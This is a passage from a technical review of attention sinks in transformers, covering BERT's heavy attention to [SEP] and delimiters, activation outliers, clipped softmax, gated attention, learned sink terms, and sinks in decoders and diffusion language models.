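Because the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, some gradient always remains that can widen the gap between scores further, so Bondarenko and colleagues expect outliers to grow as training continues. The growth should slow down, however, because the gradient for a score contains the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which shrinks along with the remaining weight. Puccetti and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their saved copies of BERT-base, the accuracy lost by removing the outliers increased until about step one million, then varied from copy to copy without a steady trend.

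### Where BERT's outliers are

Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and recorded every value in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97% of these outliers were at [SEP] tokens, periods or commas. They occurred in only seven of the 768 dimensions, mostly 180 and 720. The other five include 308 and 381, the two that Puccetti and colleagues set to zero when the vertical stripes disappeared.

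Dimension 180 had the most outliers in both layers. Bondarenko and colleagues assign it to head 3 because it falls in the third block of 64 dimensions. In their examples, this head often gives nearly all its attention to [SEP] and other delimiters, whose value vectors are small, so it adds almost nothing to the token representations. In other examples, it gives part of its attention to ordinary words, so it updates only some tokens.

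Dimension 180 does not belong to head 3 or to any other head, because each head's query and key matrices use all 768 dimensions of the incoming vector. The examples show that at least one head behaves as the explanation requires, but not that this outlier causes the behaviour. Zeroing the outliers made the stripes disappear, which is better evidence of a causal link.

### Clipped softmax and gated attention

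If attention heads need outliers only because the softmax cannot produce zeros, giving them another way to add nothing to a token's representation should make the outliers unnecessary. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two such methods.

The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\alpha_{ij}+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\quad \zeta \ge 1$$

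In their best BERT model, $\gamma = -0.025$ and $\zeta = 1$, so a weight $\alpha$ becomes $1.025\alpha - 0.025$, and any weight below 2.4% is clipped to zero. In a 128-token input, uniform attention gives each token 0.8%. A head with uniform attention would therefore output exactly zero, without needing to attend to [SEP] or produce a large gap between scores. A clipped weight also passes back no gradient, so training stops reducing it. However, a head can no longer average over the whole text, as some heads in BERT's early layers do.

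The second, gated attention, leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1:

$$o'_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(G(x_i)\big)\sum_{j=1}^{L}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

Each head has its own small network $G$, which computes the gate from the current token's vector. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to that token, regardless of the head's attention map. The simplest version increases BERT-base's size by less than 0.009%.

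The team trained BERT-base from scratch with each version, using only masked word prediction. The table gives averages over two training runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. The activations are from the attention layers' outputs.

| Model | Perplexity | Largest activation | Perplexity after 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
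| Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| Gated attention | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |

Quantisation, the practical reason for the study, stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and energy. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values. If these cover the range from 0 to 735, they are 2.9 apart, and an activation of 1 is rounded to 0. If they cover 0 to 21.5, they are 0.08 apart. One outlier can therefore erase the differences between ordinary activations. This is why the standard model becomes useless after quantisation and the other two hardly change.

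These results are stronger evidence than the 97% figure, which could reflect a third factor, such as frequency, that puts both outliers and attention on delimiters. Here only the attention formula changed, while the training text and task stayed the same, and the outliers mostly disappeared. In a control experiment with $\zeta = 1.03$ and $\gamma = 0$, which allows weights of exactly one but not exactly zero, the largest activation stayed at 741. With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, which allows exact zeros, it fell to 20. So the zeros matter, as expected under this explanation. But clipping both removes the need for a large score gap and blocks the gradient that would widen it, and the experiment does not show which effect matters more.

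The experiment also does not show that heads stop attending to delimiters. In Bondarenko and colleagues' example maps, heads in both modified models still perform partial no-ops, but without strong outliers elsewhere in the network. They do not report average attention to [SEP], so it is unclear how much of it remains. For BERT, the experiment shows that the outliers are an avoidable side effect of how heads perform no-ops with the standard softmax.

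The results for other models are less consistent. In OPT-125m, a small decoder, gating worked, but clipping worsened perplexity after quantisation from 21.2 to 37.2. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this. In the vision transformer, adding a normalisation step just after the image patches enter the model reduced the largest activation from 359 to 81, with no change to the attention mechanism. It also raised accuracy after quantisation from 69.2% to 79.6%. Adding gates as well raised accuracy only to 79.8%, and gates alone reached 79.2%. Outliers can therefore have more than one remedy, and the success of one does not prove that it addresses the only cause.

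### Gates in large language models

The largest model in Bondarenko and colleagues' study had 1.3 billion parameters. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of gating and related changes in decoders with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. In these models the heavily attended token is usually the first one in the text, not a delimiter, so the comparison tests the softmax explanation but not the choice of token. These are some of the results for the 15-billion-parameter model:

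| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |
| On the output, same for every token | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |

In the third row, where the gate can reduce a head's output by at most half, attention to the first token barely changes. It falls to 4.8% only when the gate can close, as one would expect if attending to the first token was how a head produced almost no output. Yet the restricted gate still brings nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of gating to the non-linear step it adds between the value matrix and the output matrix. Better predictions from a gated model are therefore not, by themselves, evidence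 that heavy attention to one token was harmful.

A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that receives attention. It can reduce what that token contributes to every other token, but it cannot switch a head off for one particular attending token. The head still needs a token to absorb its attention, and the first token keeps 29.7% of it. But the largest activation falls to 125, so very large activations are not necessary for this kind of attention. This limits Bondarenko and colleagues' explanation, at least for decoders. The result is less surprising given how softmax works, because leaving half the weight for other tokens requires only a modest score gap.

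Several later models use such gates. Qwen3-Next adopted the gate on the head's output, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a gate for each head in its design for the same purpose. *LT2* (2026) tested one in 1.3-billion-parameter models that run the same layers four times. Repeating the layers made the concentration of attention somewhat worse, and the gate suppressed this and slightly improved performance in every version that used softmax attention.

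Gating has a possible drawback, which *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes as head collapse, in which a few heads come to contribute most of the layer's output. It occurred with every kind of attention in the study but developed fastest in gated models. Those models still performed best at every size tested.

A gate also works best if it is present from the start of training. Bondarenko and colleagues added gates to an existing OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it for another 4,000 steps, with an extra penalty on large activations. The largest activation was 50.9, compared with 79.3 after the same additional training without gates. The published BERT would also need further training to benefit from gates.

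### Learned sinks and other changes to the softmax

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a smaller change. Each head has one extra learned number, $\beta$, in the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(\beta)+\sum_{l}\exp(s_{il})}$$

This has the same effect as adding an imaginary token whose score is always $\beta$ and whose value vector is zero. The weights on the real tokens can now sum to less than one. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and an input has 19 tokens. If all their scores are 0, they share only 11% of the attention, and the rest goes to the imaginary token and has no effect. If one of them scores 8 instead, it gets 95%. The head can therefore act on one token and do almost nothing for the next without using a delimiter.

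Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses the same formula in a 309-billion-parameter model. In 39 of its 48 layers, a token can attend only within a 128-token window. The first token of a long text soon falls outside that window, so these layers especially need a substitute for it. Xiaomi tested the learned term on a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 57.3 with no windows, 54.9 with windows but no learned term, and 58.3 with both. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the learned term made no difference.

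Other researchers have replaced the softmax. Qiu and colleagues list sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one, among promising approaches. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) cites another replacement, a rectified softmax called Softpick. Zuhri and colleagues, who created it, describe it in their paper's title as having "no attention sink, no massive activations". OpenAI and Xiaomi kept the exponential formula and changed only its denominator.

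The learned term does not always replace the real token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of OpenAI's version in a 10-billion-parameter model. In some heads the learned term took over most of the surplus attention, but in others the first token kept it. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and the developers left the term out of their final design.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) offers a possible reason. In gpt-oss, the imaginary token has no value vector, so it can absorb attention but supply nothing. The paper hypothesizes that these models still use the first token to add a roughly constant vector to the others. If so, some heavy attention to an apparently empty token serves a function that a perfect no-op could not.

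## Do delimiter tokens also carry information that the model uses?

Short value vectors fit the no-op proposal, but even a small contribution can matter if later layers use it. In February 2019, before anyone had measured these contributions, Vig suggested that attention to delimiters might spread sentence-level state to individual tokens. A month later, Vig repeated the idea and compared the [SEP] head in layer 7 with layer 0, head 0, which averages the words of a sentence. But the averaging head takes its content directly from the words, whereas a head that attends to [SEP] can pass on only what the [SEP] representation already contains, and Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] attends almost entirely to [SEP] tokens. In their 2020 survey, Rogers and colleagues still described the functions of special tokens as "not yet well understood".

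### Three claims and how to test them

Three claims about [SEP] are easy to confuse: that it stores a summary, that it works as a bias, and that attending to it adds nothing. To separate them, take one head and split [SEP]'s value vector into its average over many texts, $m$, and a remainder, $r$, that changes with the text:

$$v_{\text{SEP}} = m + r$$

A token that attends to [SEP] with weight $\alpha$ receives $\alpha(m + r)$ from it. If [SEP] stores a summary of its segment, the summary is in $r$ and the model uses it. If [SEP] works as a bias, $r$ is unimportant, and every token that attends to [SEP] receives a multiple of the same useful vector $m$. If attending to [SEP] adds nothing, both parts are too small to matter.

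The claims predict different results when a researcher alters a trained model without retraining it:

| Claim | Stop all attention to [SEP] | Set [SEP]'s value vectors to zero | Replace [SEP]'s value vectors with their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Bias | Worse | Worse | No change |
| Nothing added | Probably worse | No change | No change |

Removing [SEP] is the most obvious test but the least informative. If a token gives [SEP] 90% of its attention and [SEP] disappears, the softmax multiplies all the other weights by ten, which can do damage even if [SEP] never contributed anything. Changing only the value vectors avoids this problem, because the head's attention weights stay as they were. (A [SEP] vector that cancels part of what the words supply would look like a bias in these tests.)

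Deleting [SEP] from the input also shifts the position of every later token and removes a boundary marker, and a marker's location can be useful in itself. *Enriching Pre-trained Language Model with Entity Information for Relation Classification* (2019) describes a BERT-based model that classifies the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, with dollar and hash signs around the two mentions. When the classifier used only the [CLS] vector, leaving out the signs lowered F1 from 87.99 to 81.09. When it also used the vectors of the two mentions, F1 fell only from 89.25 to 87.98, presumably because those vectors already indicated which words mattered.

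Nobody seems to have published the two value-vector tests for [SEP] in the original BERT. The existing experiments on encoders are less direct.

### Experiments on BERT and related encoders

Using their table-search model, Chen and colleagues compared the vectors of the many [SEP] tokens within a single input. If each [SEP] summarised its own segment, these vectors should differ. The least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.78 in the first layer, and this figure rose close to 1 in higher layers. Attention from the separators also varied more in the lower layers. In one head of layer 4, the first [SEP] attended mainly to itself, while the others attended mainly to [CLS].

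These results are evidence against the [SEP] tokens holding separate summaries in the higher layers, though they could all still share one summary of the whole input. The tokens may differ in the first layer only because they start with different position vectors. Cosine similarity can also hide differences between vectors that share an outlier. For example, two vectors of 1,024 numbers with variance 1 that are unrelated except for one shared value of 100 have a similarity of about 0.91.

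Chen and colleagues also cite Ma and colleagues, who found that a classifier worked about as well with the [SEP] vector as with the [CLS] vector. [SEP] can therefore hold information about the text. But Rogers and colleagues point out that every token's vector contains at least some sentence-level information. The classifier also reads the [SEP] vector directly, so this result does not show that attention heads retrieve anything from [SEP].

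*From Graphs to Hypergraphs* (2025) has the same limitation. Its sentiment model groups RoBERTa's token vectors into clusters. Leaving the start and end tokens out of the clustering lowered accuracy from 83.44% to 80.47% on one dataset and by about two points on two others. However, these tokens stayed in RoBERTa's input, so attention to them did not change. The whole loss could also come from leaving out the start token, RoBERTa's counterpart of [CLS].

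In *Random-LTD*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2022) came closer to removing [SEP], although they aimed to make training more efficient. They pre-trained BERT-large so that a random set of tokens skipped each middle layer. A token that skips a layer keeps its vector, but no other token can attend to it there. In the more aggressive of two schedules, each middle layer at first processed only 128 of 512 tokens, so any given [SEP] skipped a given layer three times out of four. The number of tokens gradually rose until the layers processed complete inputs for about the last eighth of training. After ordinary fine-tuning, this model averaged 86.42 on four tasks, against 85.42 for a model trained normally. Always keeping the special tokens in every layer brought no extra benefit.

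So a BERT model can do well even if [SEP] isn't reliably available during most of its training. But the original BERT always had [SEP] and may have learned to depend on it. The same caution applies to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), which found that pre-training decoders with or without a special start token made little difference to later scores. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the longer-trained models scored 74.16% with the token and 74.10% without it. These results show that models can learn to do well without such tokens, but the predictions in the table are about a model that has already finished training.

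In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) intervened in Laya, an already trained 421-million-parameter encoder built on ModernBERT. Its input contains a question, several answer options and a text, with a [SEP] after each part. A marker token before each option supplies that option's score. The team blocked the markers from attending to the text and its closing [SEP] in all 28 layers, and accuracy on 320 questions stayed at 90.3%.

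This does not show that the closing [SEP] is dispensable, because the same reasoning would make the text dispensable too, and Laya is supposed to choose its answers from the text. The text can still affect the score because other tokens in the encoder could attend to it, and two further transformer layers mix all the tokens before Laya scores the options. Any information in the closing [SEP] could affect the score in the same ways. The team also never blocked [SEP] on its own, so the experiment does not test any of the three claims about it.

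### Separators in generative models

Most of the evidence that separators store content comes from decoders. A decoder's tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the period at the end of a sentence can draw on the whole sentence, while most of the words before it cannot. BERT's [SEP] lacks this advantage because every token in BERT can attend to the whole sentence.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether three decoders depend on punctuation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to judge statements as true, false or unknown from a short list of facts and rules. Then, one layer at a time, they set to zero either the vectors of the periods and the question mark or all the other vectors. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

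GPT-2's result comes mostly from the question mark, which was sufficient by itself in the last five layers. The question mark is the last token in the example prompts, and a decoder normally produces its answer from the last token, so the question mark resembles BERT's [CLS] more than [SEP]. The periods were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers. Setting a token's whole vector to zero also changes its key, so the damage could come from lost content or from attention shifting to other tokens.

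A second experiment by Chauhan and colleagues tests the summary claim more directly. They replaced the vector at a prompt's first period with the corresponding vector from another prompt, then asked a question about the other prompt. At most layers, about 20% of DeepSeek's answers matched the other prompt after the swap, but at layer 4 about 60% did. Swapping the words of the sentence became much less effective at the same layer. The period swap also had its largest effect at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it had almost no effect in Gemma. Content therefore seems to move from the words to the period in two of the three models. Swapping [SEP]'s value vectors between texts would test the summary claim in BERT.

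Other studies report that content moves into apparently minor tokens. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that information from worked examples in a prompt passes into the fixed template text around them. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation, articles and other common words consistently lowers performance, especially when a few relevant facts are scattered through a long text. This is weaker evidence that such tokens store information, because deleting words also changes what a prompt means.

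Some models store content in separators because their developers train them to. *SepLLM* (2024) describes a decoder in which each token can attend only to its neighbours, the separators and the first few tokens. Content from further back can reach a token only through the separators and first tokens, so training pushes the model to compress each segment into the separator after it. *Sep-Latent* (2026) describes a similar method for reasoning steps, which gradually reduces attention during training so that commas, periods and line breaks have to hold the content. Neither result implies that ordinary training has this effect.

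*SepLLM* also argues that ordinary models already summarise segments at separators. It claims that commas and periods are so common that their vectors resemble those of other tokens, so they receive high attention and therefore take in more information. But a token takes in information by attending to other tokens, not by receiving their attention, and in BERT, [SEP] receives a great deal of attention but attends very little to ordinary words.

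A separator can help a model even if it stores no information. *SepSeq* (2026) inserts separators into long sequences of numbers given to existing decoders. The separators attract heavy attention, which reduces attention to numbers in earlier segments and keeps the model focused on the current segment. *SepSeq* also describes separators as holding information about the preceding segment, but they can shift attention without holding any. If a separator receives 60% of a token's attention, every other weight shrinks to 40% of what it would be without the separator, whatever the separator's value vector contains.

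### "Catch, tag, release"

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a use for heavy attention that falls between a bias and a summary. In their account, a heavily attended token "catches" a group of tokens, tags them by adding the same vector to each, and "releases" them for later layers to recognise. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, a decoder, tokens fell into groups according to which of two heavily attended tokens they attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17.

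Zhang and colleagues explain the mechanism with a two-layer decoder that averages the numbers after a separator, which they also write as [SEP]. Each number $x$ enters as the pair $(x, -1)$, and [SEP] enters as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. Take the input 4, 9, [SEP], 2, 6, with $s = 100$:

1. In the first layer, 2 and 6 attend almost entirely to [SEP], which adds 100 to their second coordinate. They become (2, 99) and (6, 99).
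2. The numbers 4 and 9 come before [SEP] and cannot attend to it. They become (4, 0) and (9, 0), and [SEP] itself becomes (0, 0).
3. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to the two tokens with a second coordinate of 99 and outputs the average of their first coordinates, which is 4.

Here [SEP] supplies the same vector in every text, so replacing that vector with its average would change nothing. By the table's criteria the vector is a bias, but the model uses it to tell which numbers to average. The information lies in which tokens receive the vector. When the vector acts as a tag in this way, attention to [SEP] adds information even if [SEP] holds no summary.

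This solution would fail in BERT because the numbers before [SEP] could also attend to it and would receive the same tag. A BERT head could still tag one segment if its attention scores depended on the segment, but such a tag would be less useful because BERT already adds a segment vector to every token at the input.

The evidence that large models depend on tags is indirect. Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by half with three methods, two of which lost some of the model's heavily attended tokens. The three compressed models did about equally well on test questions without examples, but the one that kept these tokens improved more when the prompt included examples. The methods change many weights, so something other than the lost tags could explain the difference. The first version of the paper describes the mechanism as necessary for averaging, but its theorem proves only that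 the mechanism is sufficient.

The abstract of the revised version, *Attention Sinks*, claims more modestly that the mechanism emerges when a model trains on a simple task. It also reports that probes can recover meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. A tag that varies in this way is not a constant vector and is closer to a summary, but a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

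Heavily attended tokens also differ in how much they contribute. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects false output from how strongly such tokens attract attention. The classifier relies most on tokens with long value vectors. In BERT, [SEP] tends to have short value vectors where it attracts the most attention, so this result may not apply to [SEP].

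### [CLS] is a different case

Next-sentence prediction and fine-tuning both train the final [CLS] vector to support a decision about the whole input, so one would expect it to contain a summary of that input. The output layer uses this vector directly, so finding a summary there does not show that other tokens retrieve it through attention.

Brunner and colleagues found that [CLS] gets most of its context from the tokens around the first [SEP]. The tokens immediately before and after that [SEP], where one segment ends and the next begins, contribute the most, which suits next-sentence prediction.

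Attention from other tokens to [CLS] is strongest in BERT's early layers, before [CLS] can have collected much information. In the first layer, [CLS] has the same vector for every text, so attention to it can add only a constant vector or almost nothing. In later layers, [CLS] could also pass on a summary of the text, but measurements of how much it contributes conflict.

Vision transformers have a similar class token. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) reports an extreme drop in accuracy when no token can attend to that token. As with the earlier removal test, the drop could come from losing the information the class token held or from attention shifting to other tokens.

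## Are the attention sinks of later language models the same thing?

In most decoders, many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, much as BERT's heads do with [SEP]. Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. Heads seem to use both tokens in much the same way, but BERT and decoders identify their sinks by different cues, and the damage from losing a sink varies widely between models.

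### From "null attention" to attention sinks

In June 2019, the same month as Clark and colleagues' BERT study, Vig and Belinkov described the decoder version in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. They ran the small version of GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. Attention seemed to go there by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant, which is close to the no-op proposal. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and left it out of the rest of their analysis as uninformative. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found a similar share, 52%, in GPT-2 Medium.

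Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, which aimed to let decoders handle very long conversations. A decoder stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. When only the most recent ones were kept to save memory, predictions became much worse as soon as the first tokens dropped out. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, and 5.40 with the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well (5.60), so the content of those tokens hardly mattered.

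Xiao and colleagues discuss BERT only in a short appendix, with attention maps for a single sentence. In those maps, [SEP] gets a disproportionate share of attention in most layers, and they conclude that sinks probably occur in all transformers. They cite neither Clark and colleagues nor Vig, but later papers connected sinks to the earlier research. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace the idea to null attention in GPT-2 and the no-op in BERT, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* counts [SEP] and [CLS] as sinks that researchers had studied well before large language models.

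Whether BERT's tokens count as attention sinks depends partly on definitions written for other models. According to the survey, a sink must receive extreme attention and carry little information. Its numerical test compares a token's column total with the average column total, with 1,000 times the average as an example threshold. No token in BERT could pass at that threshold, because the average is always 1 and BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so a column total can't exceed 512. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, use a looser test, in which a head has a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of the attention on average. If the same test applies to [SEP], a BERT head that gives [SEP] 50% of its attention passes when the input has one [SEP], but not when two share the attention equally, since each gets only 25%.

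### The same default, a different cue

| | BERT | Decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Usual sink | [CLS], then [SEP], then periods and commas | First token, sometimes delimiters |
| Main cue | Token identity | Position |
| What the sink can attend to | Every token, though [SEP] attends mostly to [SEP] | Only itself, if it is the first token |
| Layers | [CLS] in early layers, [SEP] from layer 5 | Weak in the first few layers, strong in most later ones |
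| Value vectors | Short | Short |
| Effect of blocking it | Apparently not tested directly | Moderate to catastrophic |

The closest parallel is in how individual heads behave. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. In BERT's direct-object head, nouns similarly attend to their verbs, while most other words attend to [SEP].

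The keys are also similar. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so its scores are still high. *What are you sinking?* reports that the keys of sink tokens are about 53% as long as the average key in BERT-base and 54% in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In both kinds of model, a sink seems to need a component that most queries share and a key that matches it.

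BERT and later decoders differ in how a token comes to have that key. Xiao and colleagues argue that decoders use the first token as a sink because every later token can attend to it, which makes it the easiest to train for that role. In BERT every token can attend to every other, so no token has this advantage. Gu and colleagues tried an intermediate case, a small decoder in which the first five tokens could all attend to one another. The sink then appeared among those five tokens instead of only on the first.

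The restriction to earlier tokens also limits what the sink can contain. A decoder's first token can attend only to itself, so its vector never depends on the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same start token, that token's value vectors are always the same and cannot hold a summary of the text. BERT's [SEP] could hold one because it can attend to the words.

Gu and colleagues also tested which cue marks the first token by changing the input. The table shows the share of heads with a sink there:

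| Input | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 99% | 97% | 77% |
| Random tokens | 91% | 75% | 70% |
| One token repeated throughout | 0% | 0% | 62% |

Sinks mostly persist when the input is random tokens, so they do not depend on the meaning of the text. The results in the last row depend on how each model represents position. LLaMA and Mistral add no position vectors to their input, and Gu and colleagues prove that in such models repeated copies of one token all have the same representation, so the first copy cannot be distinguished from the others. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so its first copy remains distinguishable.

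In decoders, the first token is usually the strongest sink, but according to the survey, periods, line breaks and words with little meaning can also become sinks. BERT's preference for delimiters is therefore not unique to encoders.

### The circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces the sink to specific parts of the small GPT-2 model, starting from the term $b^Q W^{K\top} x_j^\top$, which can also produce stripes in BERT. In most of the deeper layers, this term is much larger for the first position than for any other. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position vector into a signal with huge values in three of the 768 dimensions. In later layers, the query bias and key matrix give those dimensions unusually large weight, so almost every query gives the first position a high score.

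The researchers then disabled parts of this circuit in the trained model. They used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, from film reviews, mathematics problems and program code, and measured how much attention went from the second half of each input to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| First token's identity vector set to zero | 56.1% |
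| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7% |
| Processed signals of the first two positions swapped | 3.5% |
| Query biases set to zero | 25.1% |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | 28.3% |
| Key weights for the three dimensions set to zero | 36.7% |
| Key weights for three random dimensions set to zero | 56.3% |

Replacing the first position's position vector removes the sink completely, judged against the roughly 3.4% of attention that position would get if attention were uniform. Setting the query biases to zero leaves almost half of the sink, so something outside the identified circuit also contributes.

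BERT has all the same parts, including query biases and learned position vectors. But [SEP] occurs at a different place in each input, so a fixed position vector cannot mark it. [SEP]'s identity vector could mark it if BERT's feed-forward networks turned that vector into large values that the query biases and key matrices picked up. The outliers at [SEP] fit part of this account, as does the disappearance of BERT's stripes when researchers set outlier dimensions to zero. Nobody seems to have repeated the GPT-2 interventions on BERT. If the account is right, setting [SEP]'s identity vector to zero should remove the stripe, whereas the same change to GPT-2's first token had almost no effect. [CLS] is always at position 1, so its position vector or its identity vector could produce BERT's early-layer sink.

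The study concludes that models can reach sinks by different mechanisms, because each part of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from some other model that still has a sink. Many models have no query biases, and others have sinks without feed-forward networks or position encoding. This rules out the GPT-2 circuit as a universal cause, but it does not show how the other models produce sinks. They may build a close equivalent from other parts. For example, the study suggests that a constant feature in the input could replace a missing query bias. If so, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama could share the general arrangement, in which similar queries all match one distinctive key, but produce it with different parameters.

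### When the sink disappears

Xiao and colleagues' results for Llama-2 are often taken as typical, but some of the other models they tested lost much less. The table gives perplexity on long books when a model keeps only the most recent tokens, with or without the very first ones:

| Model | No first tokens | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
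| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Training affects how much a model depends on its sink. In a 160-million-parameter model with ordinary training, dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from 18.05 to 27.87. Xiao and colleagues trained a second model with a learned placeholder token at the start of every text. This model needed only the placeholder to reach 18.01, but without it perplexity rose to 1,235. BERT saw [SEP] in every training input, so its dependence on [SEP] may be closer to the second model's dependence on the placeholder.

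None of this shows that a sink contributes useful content. Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax, which divides the missing sink's share of attention among the remaining tokens. Blocking attention to [SEP] could harm BERT in the same way.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are a better comparison with BERT than decoders, because their tokens attend in both directions. These models start from a row of mask tokens and replace them with words over many steps. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) studied three of them in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*. LLaDA-8B, trained from scratch to predict masked tokens, is the most like BERT. Dream-7B started out as a decoder, and MMaDA-8B is a version of LLaDA that also handles images.

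LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA all have sinks, but in LLaDA and Dream they often move as the model fills in the text. LLaDA's sinks form mainly on tokens with little content, with 37% on a whitespace token, 37% on the mask token and 5% on the period. In its deepest layers, the masked and unmasked tokens sometimes have separate sinks. Dream's sinks depend more on a token's position than on which token it is, and they typically move from right to left. Rulli and colleagues attribute this to Dream's origin as a decoder. MMaDA's sinks mostly stay in place. Because sinks can move, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which studies image generators, identifies them separately for every head and every step.

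LLaDA's heavy attention to whitespace and periods resembles BERT's heavy attention to delimiters. But its mask-token sinks do not fit Clark and colleagues' suggestion that heads attend to tokens that are always available, because the masks disappear as the model generates text. *One Token Is Enough* reports that a moving sink consistently has the smallest norm of any token, as sinks do in decoders. It suggests that the movement makes generation less stable, and proposes a dedicated sink token to prevent it.

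Rulli and colleagues also blocked each head's strongest sinks during generation. These are the scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems:

| Sinks blocked | LLaDA-8B | MMaDA-8B | Dream-7B | Llama-3.1-8B (decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 54% | 82% | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 53% | 79% | 2% |
| 5 | 73% | 54% | 78% | 2% |
| 10 | 55% | 37% | 75% | 1% |

The contrast is large, although the text of *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) understates Dream's loss from blocking one sink, putting it at less than 1%. The paper takes the result to mean that diffusion models have other ways to combine information. A simpler possibility is that they have spare sinks. If a head can move its attention from one whitespace token to another, blocking the first does little harm. The larger losses from blocking ten sinks fit this explanation. The test also used the previous step's attention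 to choose which tokens to block, so it would sometimes have missed a sink that had just moved.

BERT may be less robust than diffusion models to losing a sink. It processes its input only once, while Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models can postpone any word they are unsure of until a later step. But BERT's input often contains two [SEP] tokens and several punctuation marks, so BERT could have spare sinks too.

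### Surplus attention and over-mixing

Gu and colleagues attribute sinks to softmax, which forces attention weights to sum to one. Clark and colleagues' no-op proposal implicitly relies on the same constraint. When Gu and colleagues tested this by training decoders with sigmoid attention, which lacks the constraint, no sinks formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves that a softmax model must have a sink for certain tasks that depend on a trigger.

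BERT has the same softmax constraint, so this explanation easily applies to it too. The direct evidence is weaker, because the experiments that changed BERT's softmax measured outliers and did not report average attention to [SEP]. The constraint also explains why a head needs a sink, but not which token it uses.

Whether sinks form also depends on training. In Gu and colleagues' small decoders, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and they disappeared when the training set was so small that the models overfitted. This might help explain why the BERT trained on a modest amount of Java code gives its special tokens so little attention.

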